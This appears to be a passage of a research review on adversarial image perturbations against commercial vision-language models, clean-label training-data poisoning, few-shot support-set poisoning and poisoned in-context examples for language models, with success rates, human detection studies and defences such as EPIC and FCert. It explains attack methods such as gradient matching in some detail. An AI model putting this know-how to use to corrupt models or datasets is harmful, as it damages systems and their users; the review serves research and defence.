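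These percentages are approximate. In a separate run at ε = 16, the success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76% rather than 58%. With 1,000 pairs of pictures, it was 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7. The rule for counting successes has an even larger effect. If an answer has to contain every keyword that people assigned to the target picture, the success rate on GPT-6 Astra falls from 68% to 21%.

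The success rate at a fixed ε also depends on how good current attacks are. Against GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16, AttackVLM, an attack from 2023, succeeded in 2% of attempts, and M-Attack succeeded in 40%. Adding two more public models to the four encoders raised M-Attack-V2's success rate from 60% to 73% in the main comparison, with no change in the budget. A low success rate today is therefore weak evidence that ε = 4 is safe.

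A version of the attack that averages two crops takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card and sends no queries to the commercial model while computing the perturbation. Saving the altered image as a compressed JPEG, as many websites do, barely protected two of the three older models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Compression changed the success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7, but lowered it from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. A heavy form of purification, which adds noise to the image and has an image generator remove it, cut success to between 6% and 8%. But this nearly redraws the image, so a service that did it to every upload might lose details its users need.

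### What people notice

Zhao and colleagues also showed people 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". Participants labelled 42% of the altered images "perturbed" at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8.

These detection rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rates, since a participant who flagged every image would catch every altered one. Participants wrongly flagged 2% of clean images at ε = 16 and 6.9% at ε = 8. Subtracting these false alarms from the detection rates leaves 40 percentage points at ε = 16 and 20.5 at ε = 8. By this measure, halving ε roughly halved people's ability to tell altered images from clean ones, a larger effect than the detection rates alone suggest.

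False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where altered images are rare. If one image in 1,000 were altered, a reviewer with the same rates at ε = 16 would flag about 20 clean images per 1,000 and would flag the altered one about 42% of the time, so about one flag in 49 would be correct. At ε = 8, about one flag in 250 would be correct.

Redgrave and Czajka found much higher detection at the same nominal budget. They recruited 330 people online and first showed them an unaltered image beside one altered at 8/255, then another unaltered image beside one altered at 1/255. Each participant then judged 50 bird images, made up of ten photographs in their original form and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They flagged most of the images altered at 4/255 or more, and over 80% at 8/255.

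The figures of 27.4% and over 80% can both be correct, because the studies tested people under different conditions. In the bird study, four out of five images were altered, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would be right 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but don't discuss it. If people flagged half of the clean images, a detection rate of 80% would be only 30 points above the false-alarm rate. If they flagged 5%, the difference would be 75 points. Their participants also saw five versions of each photograph, which made comparison easier, and the two studies used different attacks and different pictures.

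In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) altered photographs so that a face recognition system would no longer match two pictures of the same person. One of their attacks, NES, estimates gradients from the system's answers and could use up to 10,000 queries per image, perhaps more than a real service would allow. Raising ε from 10 to 16 increased the attack's success rate from 76% to 95.6% and human accuracy from 47% to 64%.

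The 64% accuracy covers altered and unaltered faces together, so guessing would give about 50%. Eleven online workers judged each image after seeing one unaltered face and one heavily altered one, and the majority answer counted. A single viewer would probably do worse than 64%, because if eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 100 images per attack, chance also has a fair effect on these numbers, and accuracy dipped to 60% at ε = 20 before reaching 82% at ε = 50. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues don't specify which distance ε limits, so their 16 may not be the 16 brightness steps in the M-Attack-V2 study.

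Participants in all three experiments were told that some images had been altered. Someone scrolling past a picture without a warning would probably notice less, and an investigator who could enlarge it and compare it with the original would notice more. Detection also depends on screen size, brightness and viewing time, so none of these rates is the general probability that people detect a given ε. Some attackers may not mind if people notice the change.

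The two curves can still be compared roughly. A white-box attacker can make an ordinary bird classifier get nearly every answer wrong with a perturbation of 1/255, which people rarely see. Against GPT-6 Astra, an attacker has to trade secrecy for success. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased success from 44% to 68% but also made the images easier to spot.

### Equal budgets with unequal visibility

Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can differ in how easy they are to see. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all with ε = 16. They told participants that exactly half of the images were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

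| Attack | Picked as altered | Average ℓ2 size | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 | 11% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 | 60% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 | 40% |

Participants picked images from AnyAttack almost three times as often as those from M-Attack, though both had the same perturbation budget. Pick rates have to average 50%, so they rank the attacks against each other and don't measure detection. This is why M-Attack-V2 can score 32% here and 42% in the other test. The ℓ2 distance doesn't predict the ranking either, since SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack but was picked much less often. The two attacks picked least often were also the most successful, so a more visible attack isn't necessarily stronger.

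The face-recognition experiment found an equally large difference. At ε = 16, NES and another attack, Square, had almost the same success rate (95.6% and 96%), but human accuracy was 64% for NES and 95% for Square. NES stops as soon as the system gives the wrong answer, whereas Square uses its whole budget on every image, and its changes had an average ℓ2 size more than twice as large. An evaluation that reports only ε and the success rate would make the two attacks look equivalent.

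### When the altered image shows something else

People can notice that an image has been altered and still read it correctly. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain et al., 2019) attacked programs that locate people's joints in photographs and reported that the changes didn't interfere with human performance. When benchmarks keep the original label for every altered image, they assume that people would still give it that label. If a perturbation turns a picture of a house into what most people would call a road, a model that answers "road" has arguably made no mistake.

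Fort claims that perturbations within 8/255 can mislead people as well as models. Attacks within that limit changed the multi-resolution defence's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for another. In November 2024, Fort showed both altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes to choose from, and most people gave the same wrong answers as the model.

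Two images are enough to show that the assumption can fail, but not how often. Fort gives no vote counts and doesn't compare the answers with those for the unaltered images. A short list of classes also makes it easier to choose the wrong one when a picture is small and unclear.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack defeated their best model. They estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of all the attacked images, which would put human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%. The estimate is rough because only three people rated the images.

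It would still change the count of successful attacks considerably. Their model had a robust accuracy of 74%, or 26 failures per 100 images. If ten of those 100 images no longer show what their label says, up to 38% of the failures aren't clear mistakes. If all ten are failures, leaving them out gives 74 correct answers out of 90, or about 82%. We can't simply apply the same correction to the leaderboard's best model, because an attack produces different images for each model it targets.

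The correction is likely to be largest for the most robust models. An ordinary network fails after changes that leave the picture looking the same to people. To defeat a robust network, an attack has to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images computed on robust networks misled people more easily. This also limits how much better defences can achieve on the benchmark. Their projections for larger models and datasets level off near 90%, and they estimate that even matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

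Label changes can't explain the collapse of ordinary classifiers at 1/255, where people seldom notice any change. Their role in M-Attack-V2's results is less clear. Zhao and colleagues observe that perturbations in successful attacks contain clearer shapes from the target picture, but they asked participants only whether an image looked altered, not what it showed. If a faint outline of the target is visible at ε = 16, a model that mentions the target may be describing something actually in the image.

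## Experiments on poisoned training images: both budgets varied

In most of these experiments, the attacker wants a model to misclassify one particular image, the target, which the attacker can't change. For example, the attacker might want a photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador. The attacker can alter some of the training photographs of Labradors by at most ε each, and all of them keep their correct label. The attack succeeds if the newly trained model classifies the otter as a Labrador, and any other wrong answer counts as a failure. All values of ε below are in brightness steps on a 0–255 scale.

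### How altered images steer training

Without a perturbation budget, the attacker could add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador", and each training step on it would push the model towards that wrong label. Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, alters photographs of Labradors so that they still look ordinary but training on them pushes the model in nearly the same direction.

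The attack compares two gradients, both taken with respect to the model's parameters rather than the pixels. One, g, is the gradient of the model's error on the otter when its label is "Labrador". The other, h, is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned Labradors with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the Labradors to minimise

1 − (g·h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the victim takes a training step of 0.01 times h to reduce the error on the Labradors, the error on the mislabelled otter also falls, by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24.

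The attacker needs one trained network, which can be public, and keeps its parameters fixed while adjusting the pixels. Victims usually crop and flip their images at random during training, so the attacker does the same while computing the pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16, this raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the error on the mislabelled target keeps falling if the two gradients stay less than 90 degrees apart and the training steps are small enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the attacker matches the gradients at only one setting of the parameters and the victim's network passes through many others.

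### From fine-tuning to full training

Earlier clean-label attacks worked mainly on transfer learning, in which the victim starts from a trained network and adapts it with a smaller dataset. Feature collision, from 2018, alters a training image until the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target. If the victim trains only the last layer, that layer can hardly separate the two. When the victim trains a network from scratch, the representations change and the collision disappears.

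Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) overcame this problem in *MetaPoison*. Their attack simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures how they affect the model's answer on the target, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. It uses 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poison doesn't depend on one network's parameters. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ε = 8 and a small additional colour change, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded under the same conditions.

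Success fell most when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, or from 500 images to 50. Some attacks still worked with five images, and a single altered dog image occasionally poisoned one type of network. Huang and colleagues also tried smaller perturbations and report notable success at ε = 2 with half the usual colour change. They tested this on only one target, which is enough to show that such small changes can work but not how often.

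These victim networks were trained without random crops and flips by default. When Geiping and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 under more usual conditions, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and gradient matching in 90%. Gradient matching was also fast enough for ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. It took less than four hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and ε = 8, it succeeded against newly trained networks 80% of the time.

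That figure represents eight successes out of ten targets, with one network trained for each. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The attack is also harder than the poisoned share suggests. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size and all the poisoned images come from one of them, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of a class. At 0.1%, the share in several other ImageNet experiments, the attacker has to control nearly every training photograph of a Labrador.

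### Changing one budget at a time

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), which studies transfer learning, provides the clearest comparison of the two budgets. The attack alters several images so that the average of their representations is close to the target's. The poisoned images then surround the target, which makes a network unfamiliar to the attacker more likely to also put the target in their class.

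The victim trained the last layer of a network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. The attacker altered some of the ships so that one particular frog would be classified as a ship. Aghakhani and colleagues repeated this for 50 frogs and eight victim networks, whose exact parameters the attacker didn't know. With ε fixed at 25.5, they changed the number of poisoned ships:

| Poisoned ships | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
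|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 images | 0.6% | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Attack success | 28% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 57.75% |

They then fixed the number of ships at five and changed ε:

| ε | 2.6 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 51 | 76.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 4.5% | 33% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 39.75% | 43.25% |

Doubling the number of ships from five to ten added about 15 percentage points, while doubling ε from 12.8 to 25.5 added only two. The small changes at larger ε could be chance. Even at ε = 76.5, five ships did worse than seven at ε = 25.5.

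The attack stops improving as ε grows because the ships' average representation soon stops moving closer to the target. Most of the remaining failures occur because some clean frogs in the training set also lie close to the target, and the victim's classifier learns from them to label that region as frog. Larger changes to the ships don't move those frogs, but additional ships can outnumber them. The attacker therefore can't freely substitute one budget for the other, even though the product rule for shifting an average might suggest it.

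The pattern is different for gradient matching against networks trained from scratch. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports success rates of 25% at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 16, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The two experiments used different targets, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. At ε = 16, Geiping and colleagues found success rates of 90% with 1% of the images poisoned, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%, so poisoning more images hardly helped.

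Yang and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. They looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that could make an attack succeed on its own. This group was about 8% of the 500 poisoned images in from-scratch training and about 90% in transfer learning. From-scratch poisons have to match a gradient covering every layer, and few images can do this within a small ε. In transfer learning, the gradient covers only the last layer, so most images can match it. A larger ε probably helps from-scratch attacks by letting more of the poisoned images match the gradient.

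Poisoning a larger share of the training images can help an attacker who has several targets, but not always. With four targets at ε = 16, Geiping and colleagues measured an average success rate per target of 36% at a poisoned share of 1%, 65% at 4%, and 46% at 6%.

### The same attacks under common conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original tests of several attacks and then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per experiment, usually with randomly chosen targets. The table gives success rates for three attacks. Convex polytope is the predecessor of Bullseye Polytope, and the clean-label backdoor uses a small patch as its trigger.

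| Attack | Original conditions | ε reduced to 8 | Different victim network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 10% | 80% |

Feature collision originally had no hard limit on ε, while convex polytope used 25.5 and the backdoor used 16. Convex polytope lost little effectiveness at the smaller ε, which fits the plateau in the Bullseye Polytope results. The backdoor attack, which targets training from scratch, lost most of its effect when ε was halved. Its success also fell from 86% to 1% when the victim followed ordinary training practice by normalising the images and adding random crops and flips.

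Dataset size mattered even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%:

| Attack | 5 of 500 images | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |

Convex polytope would rank far above the backdoor in an evaluation with 500 images and far below it in one with 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that researchers can't compare attacks on datasets of different sizes by fixing the poisoned share. Fixing the number of poisoned images isn't enough either, since 500 of them helped one of these attacks but not another.

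They therefore proposed a benchmark that fixes ε at 8 and specifies the dataset, the number of poisoned images and the victim networks. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 25 of 2,500 images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's exact network, but averaged 8.5% on two other architectures. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the same poisoned images on a network with the original architecture but different parameters, and the attack succeeded only 10% of the time, so knowing the architecture without the parameters barely helped. The much higher success rates in their own experiments depended on 18 substitute networks and a larger ε.

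In the tests where networks are trained from scratch, the attacker alters 500 of 50,000 images. Bullseye Polytope had an average success rate of about 2%. Gradient matching, with poison computed on one architecture, succeeded in 45% of trials against new networks of that architecture but only 8% against VGG11, the least similar one. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 figure to 35% without changing either budget by computing the poison on six networks of three architectures, including VGG11. As with evasion, a low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker used too few substitute networks.

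The attacks ranked differently on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 from-scratch trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32%). This difference is too small to show which attack is better.

Longer training can also strengthen an attack. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the same published gradient-matching images, and the attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200. The 45% matches the benchmark's figure, and their 86% for Bullseye Polytope is close to the earlier 85%, so another group has reproduced these early results under the same conditions.

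### Finding the poisoned images

"Clean-label" attacks don't always produce clean-looking images. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that the feature collision attack made unrecognisable and an aeroplane that the convex polytope attack covered in noise at ε = 25.5. The main Bullseye Polytope experiments used the same large budget, and a reviewer could easily look through all 500 training images. At about ε = 8, where human detection rates varied widely in the evasion experiments, attacks with five poisoned ship images still succeeded 33% of the time.

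Checking the trained model's accuracy is unlikely to reveal the attack. Gradient matching changed accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 0.1 percentage points, so defenders have mostly tried to filter the training data.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested two filters that compare the network's representations of the images. The nearest-neighbour filter removes an image if its label isn't the most common among its k closest neighbours. The centroid filter removes the images farthest from the average of their class. Increasing the poison count made the attack more successful and also weakened both filters:

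| Poisoned ships | No filter | Nearest neighbours, k = 8 | Centroid, 10% of each class removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 57.75% | 31.25% | 37.5% |

Poisoned ships lie near one another, so enough of them can form a majority in their neighbourhood. The defender can counter this by comparing more neighbours, and setting their number, k, to about twice the number of poisoned images stopped nearly all the attacks. With ten poisoned ships, this meant removing about 31 images, 21 of them clean. The centroid filter did much worse against 25 poisoned ships, which made up half of their class. Removing 40% of the whole dataset reduced the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

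These results support De Gaspari and colleagues' view that such filters need a low poisoned share. The theorem on spectral signatures concerns a different kind of filter, one that a larger share helps.

Geiping and colleagues found that filtering was barely better than random removal against gradient matching. When they removed 500 images, an outlier filter caught 248 poisoned ones, while random removal would have caught 200. However, they had poisoned 4% of the training images and 40% of the affected class, which makes filtering very difficult. At a poisoned share of 1% and ε = 8, Yang and colleagues found that spectral signatures reduced gradient matching's success from 45% to 10%, so the early claim that filters fail against this attack doesn't hold at every poisoned share.

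Their own defence, EPIC, looks for poison during training:

1. Train normally for a few passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the other images.
3. Assign every image to its nearest representative, and remove any representative that has no other image assigned to it.
4. Continue training, and repeat the search every few passes.

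Effective poisoned images are easier to find this way. Matching the target moves their gradients away from those of the rest of their class, and because the images start from different photographs, their gradients also move away from one another. Less effective poisoned images stay in larger groups, where the filter does not remove them, but they do little harm.

Increasing ε from 8 to 16 made gradient matching stronger, but EPIC prevented about 89% of otherwise successful attacks at both values. In these training runs of 40 passes, with 10% of the images chosen as representatives, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to about 2.7% at ε = 8 and from 90% to 10% at ε = 16. Choosing 20% as representatives reduced success at ε = 16 to zero but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 89%. The tests at ε = 16 covered only 20 targets.

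These attacks weren't designed to evade EPIC. An attacker who knew about it could try to create effective poisoned images with similar gradients, so that none was isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and possibly make the attack less effective, but they didn't test it.

De Gaspari and colleagues' 2024 defence for transfer learning also relies on effective poison being distinguishable from clean images. It uses a trained network to compute a "characteristic vector" for each image, and filters out images whose vectors don't fit their class. An attacker who knew about this filter could try to evade it too.

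Defenders can also limit the influence of every image instead of searching for poisoned ones. Differentially private training does this by clipping gradients and adding noise. When Geiping and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### One photograph and a known training process

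Many of these attacks target one exact image file, but a real attacker may want a system to misclassify an object, such as a car, that a camera could photograph from any angle. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image from left to right, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% and convex polytope's from 88% to 40%.

The attacker can prepare for some of this variation. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of rotating cars and computed the poison from five views of each car instead of one. With the same number of poisoned images, the success rate on views the attacker hadn't used rose by about 16 percentage points, to just under 50%. However, the cars and camera set-up stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a street at night.

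The attacker in most of these tests also has data that a real outsider might lack. In the main Bullseye Polytope experiments, the attacker trained substitute networks on the same images used to train the victim's original network. When the two training sets did not overlap, the attack succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

Two tests on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its training process, are closer to a real attack. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned, and the resulting model gave the wrong label they had chosen in more than 15% of cases. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a slightly reduced ImageNet at ε = 32, and the attack succeeded in one of five training runs on a single target. These results show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the network, but they are too few to estimate how often. In both tests, the researchers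 uploaded the whole dataset themselves, so they didn't have to get poisoned images into someone else's collection.

That step may be hardest for attacks that need a large part of one class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. For each class, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. If a 1,000-class dataset were collected this way, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of all the images. That is a fifth of the smallest share for which Geiping and colleagues state a success rate on ImageNet.

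## Experiments on poisoned support sets in few-shot learning

An attacker would need more than a hundred photographs to control 10% of one class in ImageNet. In a few-shot class of five photographs, one altered photograph is enough to control 20%.

### How one image can move a class

A prototypical network, one of the simplest few-shot classifiers, turns each support image into a list of numbers called features. It averages the features of each class to get a prototype and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest prototype.

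Suppose each image has only one feature. Five dogs all have the value 0 and five cats have the value 10, so a query image with the value 3 counts as a dog. An attacker changes one cat's value to −15. The cat prototype, which is the class average, drops from 10 to 5, and the query image is now closer to it (a distance of 2) than to the dog prototype (3). In a class of 5,000 cats, the same change would lower the average by only 0.005.

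In other few-shot learners, the support set has even more influence. Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, which summarises the whole support set and uses the summary to scale and shift the network's internal features. Altering one support image can therefore change how the network represents every other image, including the queries.

### The joint attack and the swap attack

The attacker in these experiments wants the classifier to fail on all future queries. All labels stay correct. The attack chooses perturbations δ for the support images x to maximise

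L(f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the set of support labels, g is the step that adapts the classifier to the support set, f is the adapted classifier, and L is its error on a batch of practice queries x* with labels y*. The attacker uses projected gradient descent and calculates the gradient through the adaptation step, so it optimizes the altered images jointly.

As a baseline, Oldewage and colleagues used a "swap" attack. The attacker alters query images one at a time, as in ordinary evasion, until the adapted classifier gets them wrong, then puts them into the support set with their correct labels. This takes much less computation because the attacker doesn't have to calculate gradients through the adaptation step.

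In the white-box test, the attacker altered 20% of the support images in every class with ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. These are the percentages of new queries that Simple CNAPs classified correctly:

| Images | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
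| Handwritten digits | 90.3 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

The joint attack did far more damage on every dataset. It was even stronger on the practice queries, where it cut ImageNet accuracy to 1.5%. But this attacker needs access to images in every class, and some support sets in the benchmark contain up to 500 images, so poisoning 20% of a set can mean altering 100 images.

### Three transfer scenarios

Oldewage and colleagues then computed attacks on one network and tried them on others, using CIFAR-100. The first target was the same network with its adjustment to the support set switched off. The second was a separate network trained on the same data under similar conditions. The table gives accuracy on the original network, which served as the substitute, and on the separate one:

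| Support images altered | Substitute, joint attack | Separate network, no attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ε = 1 | 3.6% | 38.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| All, ε = 0.3 | 3.2% | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Half, ε = 0.3 | 3.6% | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The effect of the two budgets hardly shows in white-box accuracy, which is nearly the same in all three scenarios. On the separate network, cutting ε from 1 to 0.3 reduced the relative drop in accuracy from 87% to 74%, and then halving the share of altered images reduced it to 28%. The original network with its adjustment switched off also lost much less accuracy when half the images were clean. Its accuracy fell from 50.5% to 32.7% under the joint attack and to 28.2% under the swap attack.

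The attack transferred even less when it poisoned a smaller share of the support set. A variant that poisoned 20% of the set at ε = 0.3 lowered accuracy on the separate network from 55.1% to 51.7%. The swap attack lowered it to 48.4%. The white-box attack poisoned the same share with a much smaller perturbation and did far more damage, mostly because the attacker knew the network.

Oldewage and colleagues call the scenario with ε = 1 the weakest, meaning the least convincing as a threat, although it gives the attacker the most power. Anyone looking at the images could infer that someone had tampered with them, and an attacker is unlikely to control a whole support set.

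Oldewage and colleagues describe ε = 0.3 as "mostly imperceptible", which is hard to accept. They state ε as a fraction of the pixel range, so this budget allows a change of about 77 brightness steps. But their printed algorithm caps the absolute change at ε, which would give about 38 steps on their scale from −1 to 1. Either figure is more than twice the 16 steps at which people in one of the earlier experiments flagged 42% of altered images. Oldewage and colleagues report no test with people. The scenario with half the images altered has a more plausible poisoned share than the other two, but its perturbation budget is not plausible for an attacker who has to stay hidden.

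### Why the joint attack loses its advantage

One explanation is that the joint attack fits the substitute network too closely. Another is that it depends on the clean images around the poisoned ones, which a different network represents differently. Oldewage and colleagues tested several remedies:

- They relabelled the substitute's support set with the target's own predictions, which requires some access to the target. With half the images altered, this lowered the separate network's accuracy from 28.9% to 19.2% under the joint attack and from 29.9% to 21.4% under the swap attack.
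- They spent half of the steps on ordinary evasion before starting the joint attack, which didn't help.
- They kept changing the clean images while computing the attack, which didn't help either.
- They randomly switched off parts of the substitute's adjustment layers, which helped slightly at best.

None of these gave the joint attack what they considered a significant lead over the swap attack. After relabelling, the 95% confidence intervals don't quite overlap, so the joint attack may have had a small advantage there, but hardly enough to make it worthwhile.

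On ImageNet, the swap attack transferred better than the joint attack. With ε = 0.1, it cut the separate network's accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while the joint attack cut it to 41.8%. Strangely, the same swap images reduced the accuracy of the network they were designed for only from 54.1% to 50.9%. Oldewage and colleagues don't explain this, so it isn't clear why the swap images transfer.

They conclude that the joint attack can't be used in real life because it transfers poorly and attackers rarely have access to a target's internal workings. This conclusion may be too strong, because they computed each attack on a single substitute network, and poisoning attacks on ordinary classifiers transferred much better when researchers used several.

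### Defending a support set

A defender can replace the average with a measure that one extreme image can't shift. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) measures the distance from the query to every support image in a class, discards equal numbers of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. With five images per class, it discards the two largest and two smallest distances and keeps the middle one.

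In the example with cats and dogs, the distances from the query to the cats are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 18 after the attack. The median is still 7, compared with 3 for the dogs, so the query is still classified as a dog. The attacker would have to alter three of the five cats to change the classification.

The method also calculates how many altered images each prediction can withstand, whatever the attacker does to their pixels or labels. This number may be lower than two if the clean images in a class vary a lot. The method guarantees nothing if the attacker alters at least half of a class, and it has nothing to discard when a class has only one or two images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the accuracy guaranteed against any attack was higher than the accuracy of a prototypical network under one particular attack. Classifying a query took about as long with either method.

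However, the proof requires a network that doesn't change with the support set. In Simple CNAPs, a poisoned image can also change the distances to the clean images, so the guarantee doesn't cover the system that Oldewage and colleagues attacked.

Discarding extreme distances also fails if the attacker controls one class completely. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who alters all five support images of one class by up to 3, 6 or 12 brightness steps. With five classes, this is 20% of the support set. The attacker wants the classifier to reject genuine images of that class. The attack usually still worked when the other four classes changed.

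The altered images gave themselves away by being unusually similar to the classifier. When a prototypical network had to classify one of them using the other four, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for clean images. The detector uses this as follows:

1. Set aside one of the five images.
2. Pass the other four through an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images and tends to remove small perturbations.
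3. Measure how much this changes the classifier's scores for the image set aside.
4. Flag the support set if the change is large.

For all three classifiers that Tan and colleagues tested, a poisoned set scored higher than a clean one in at least 99.7% of comparisons at 12 steps. When the attacker altered only one of the five images, both the attack and the detector worked less well. These attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to make perturbations that survive the autoencoder.

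### Poisoned examples in prompts

A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which serve as the support set. This is called in-context learning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that the usual poisoning defences may not work well here because in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, altered a pool of labelled examples from which a user draws five at random for each prompt. They changed up to five words, characters or tokens per example and kept the labels correct. They searched for the changes that most disturbed the internal representations of Llama2-7B, a small open model.

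When the whole pool was poisoned with synonyms, this model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give 50%, so the model must often have reversed its answers or given neither label. The same examples reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%. GPT-4's largest drop on any of the five tasks was 16 percentage points, more than the "up to 10%" that *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* reports.

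Poisoning a smaller share of the pool still reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews, by over 7% when a tenth was poisoned and by 15% when a fifth was. A prompt with five random examples contains at least one poisoned example 41% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. The poisoned share of the pool is therefore a poor guide to the share in any one prompt, which might be 0%, 20% or 40%.

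Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the poisoned examples restored Llama2-7B's accuracy to 80.2% when the attack had added meaningless tokens, but only to 52.1% when it had used synonyms.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how many bad examples it takes. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, put 32 labelled film reviews in each prompt and replaced some with edited versions. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a favourable review and updated its label to "negative", so every example remained correct. These are the accuracies on ordinary reviews for two small models:

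| Edited examples (of 32) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

Editing half of the examples hardly reduced accuracy, but editing the last few that remained reduced it a lot. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected even when Qiu and colleagues edited every example. The position of the edited examples also mattered. With 28 edited examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 72.9% when they were placed randomly and 58.1% when they came last, next to the query. Other small models were more sensitive to edits at the start.

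By contrast, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) found that a single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58, across two tasks and prompts with up to eight examples. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for, and the corrupted example used a different operation from the rest. When that example caused Qwen3-4B to change a correct answer to a wrong one, 81% of the wrong answers followed the corrupted operation.

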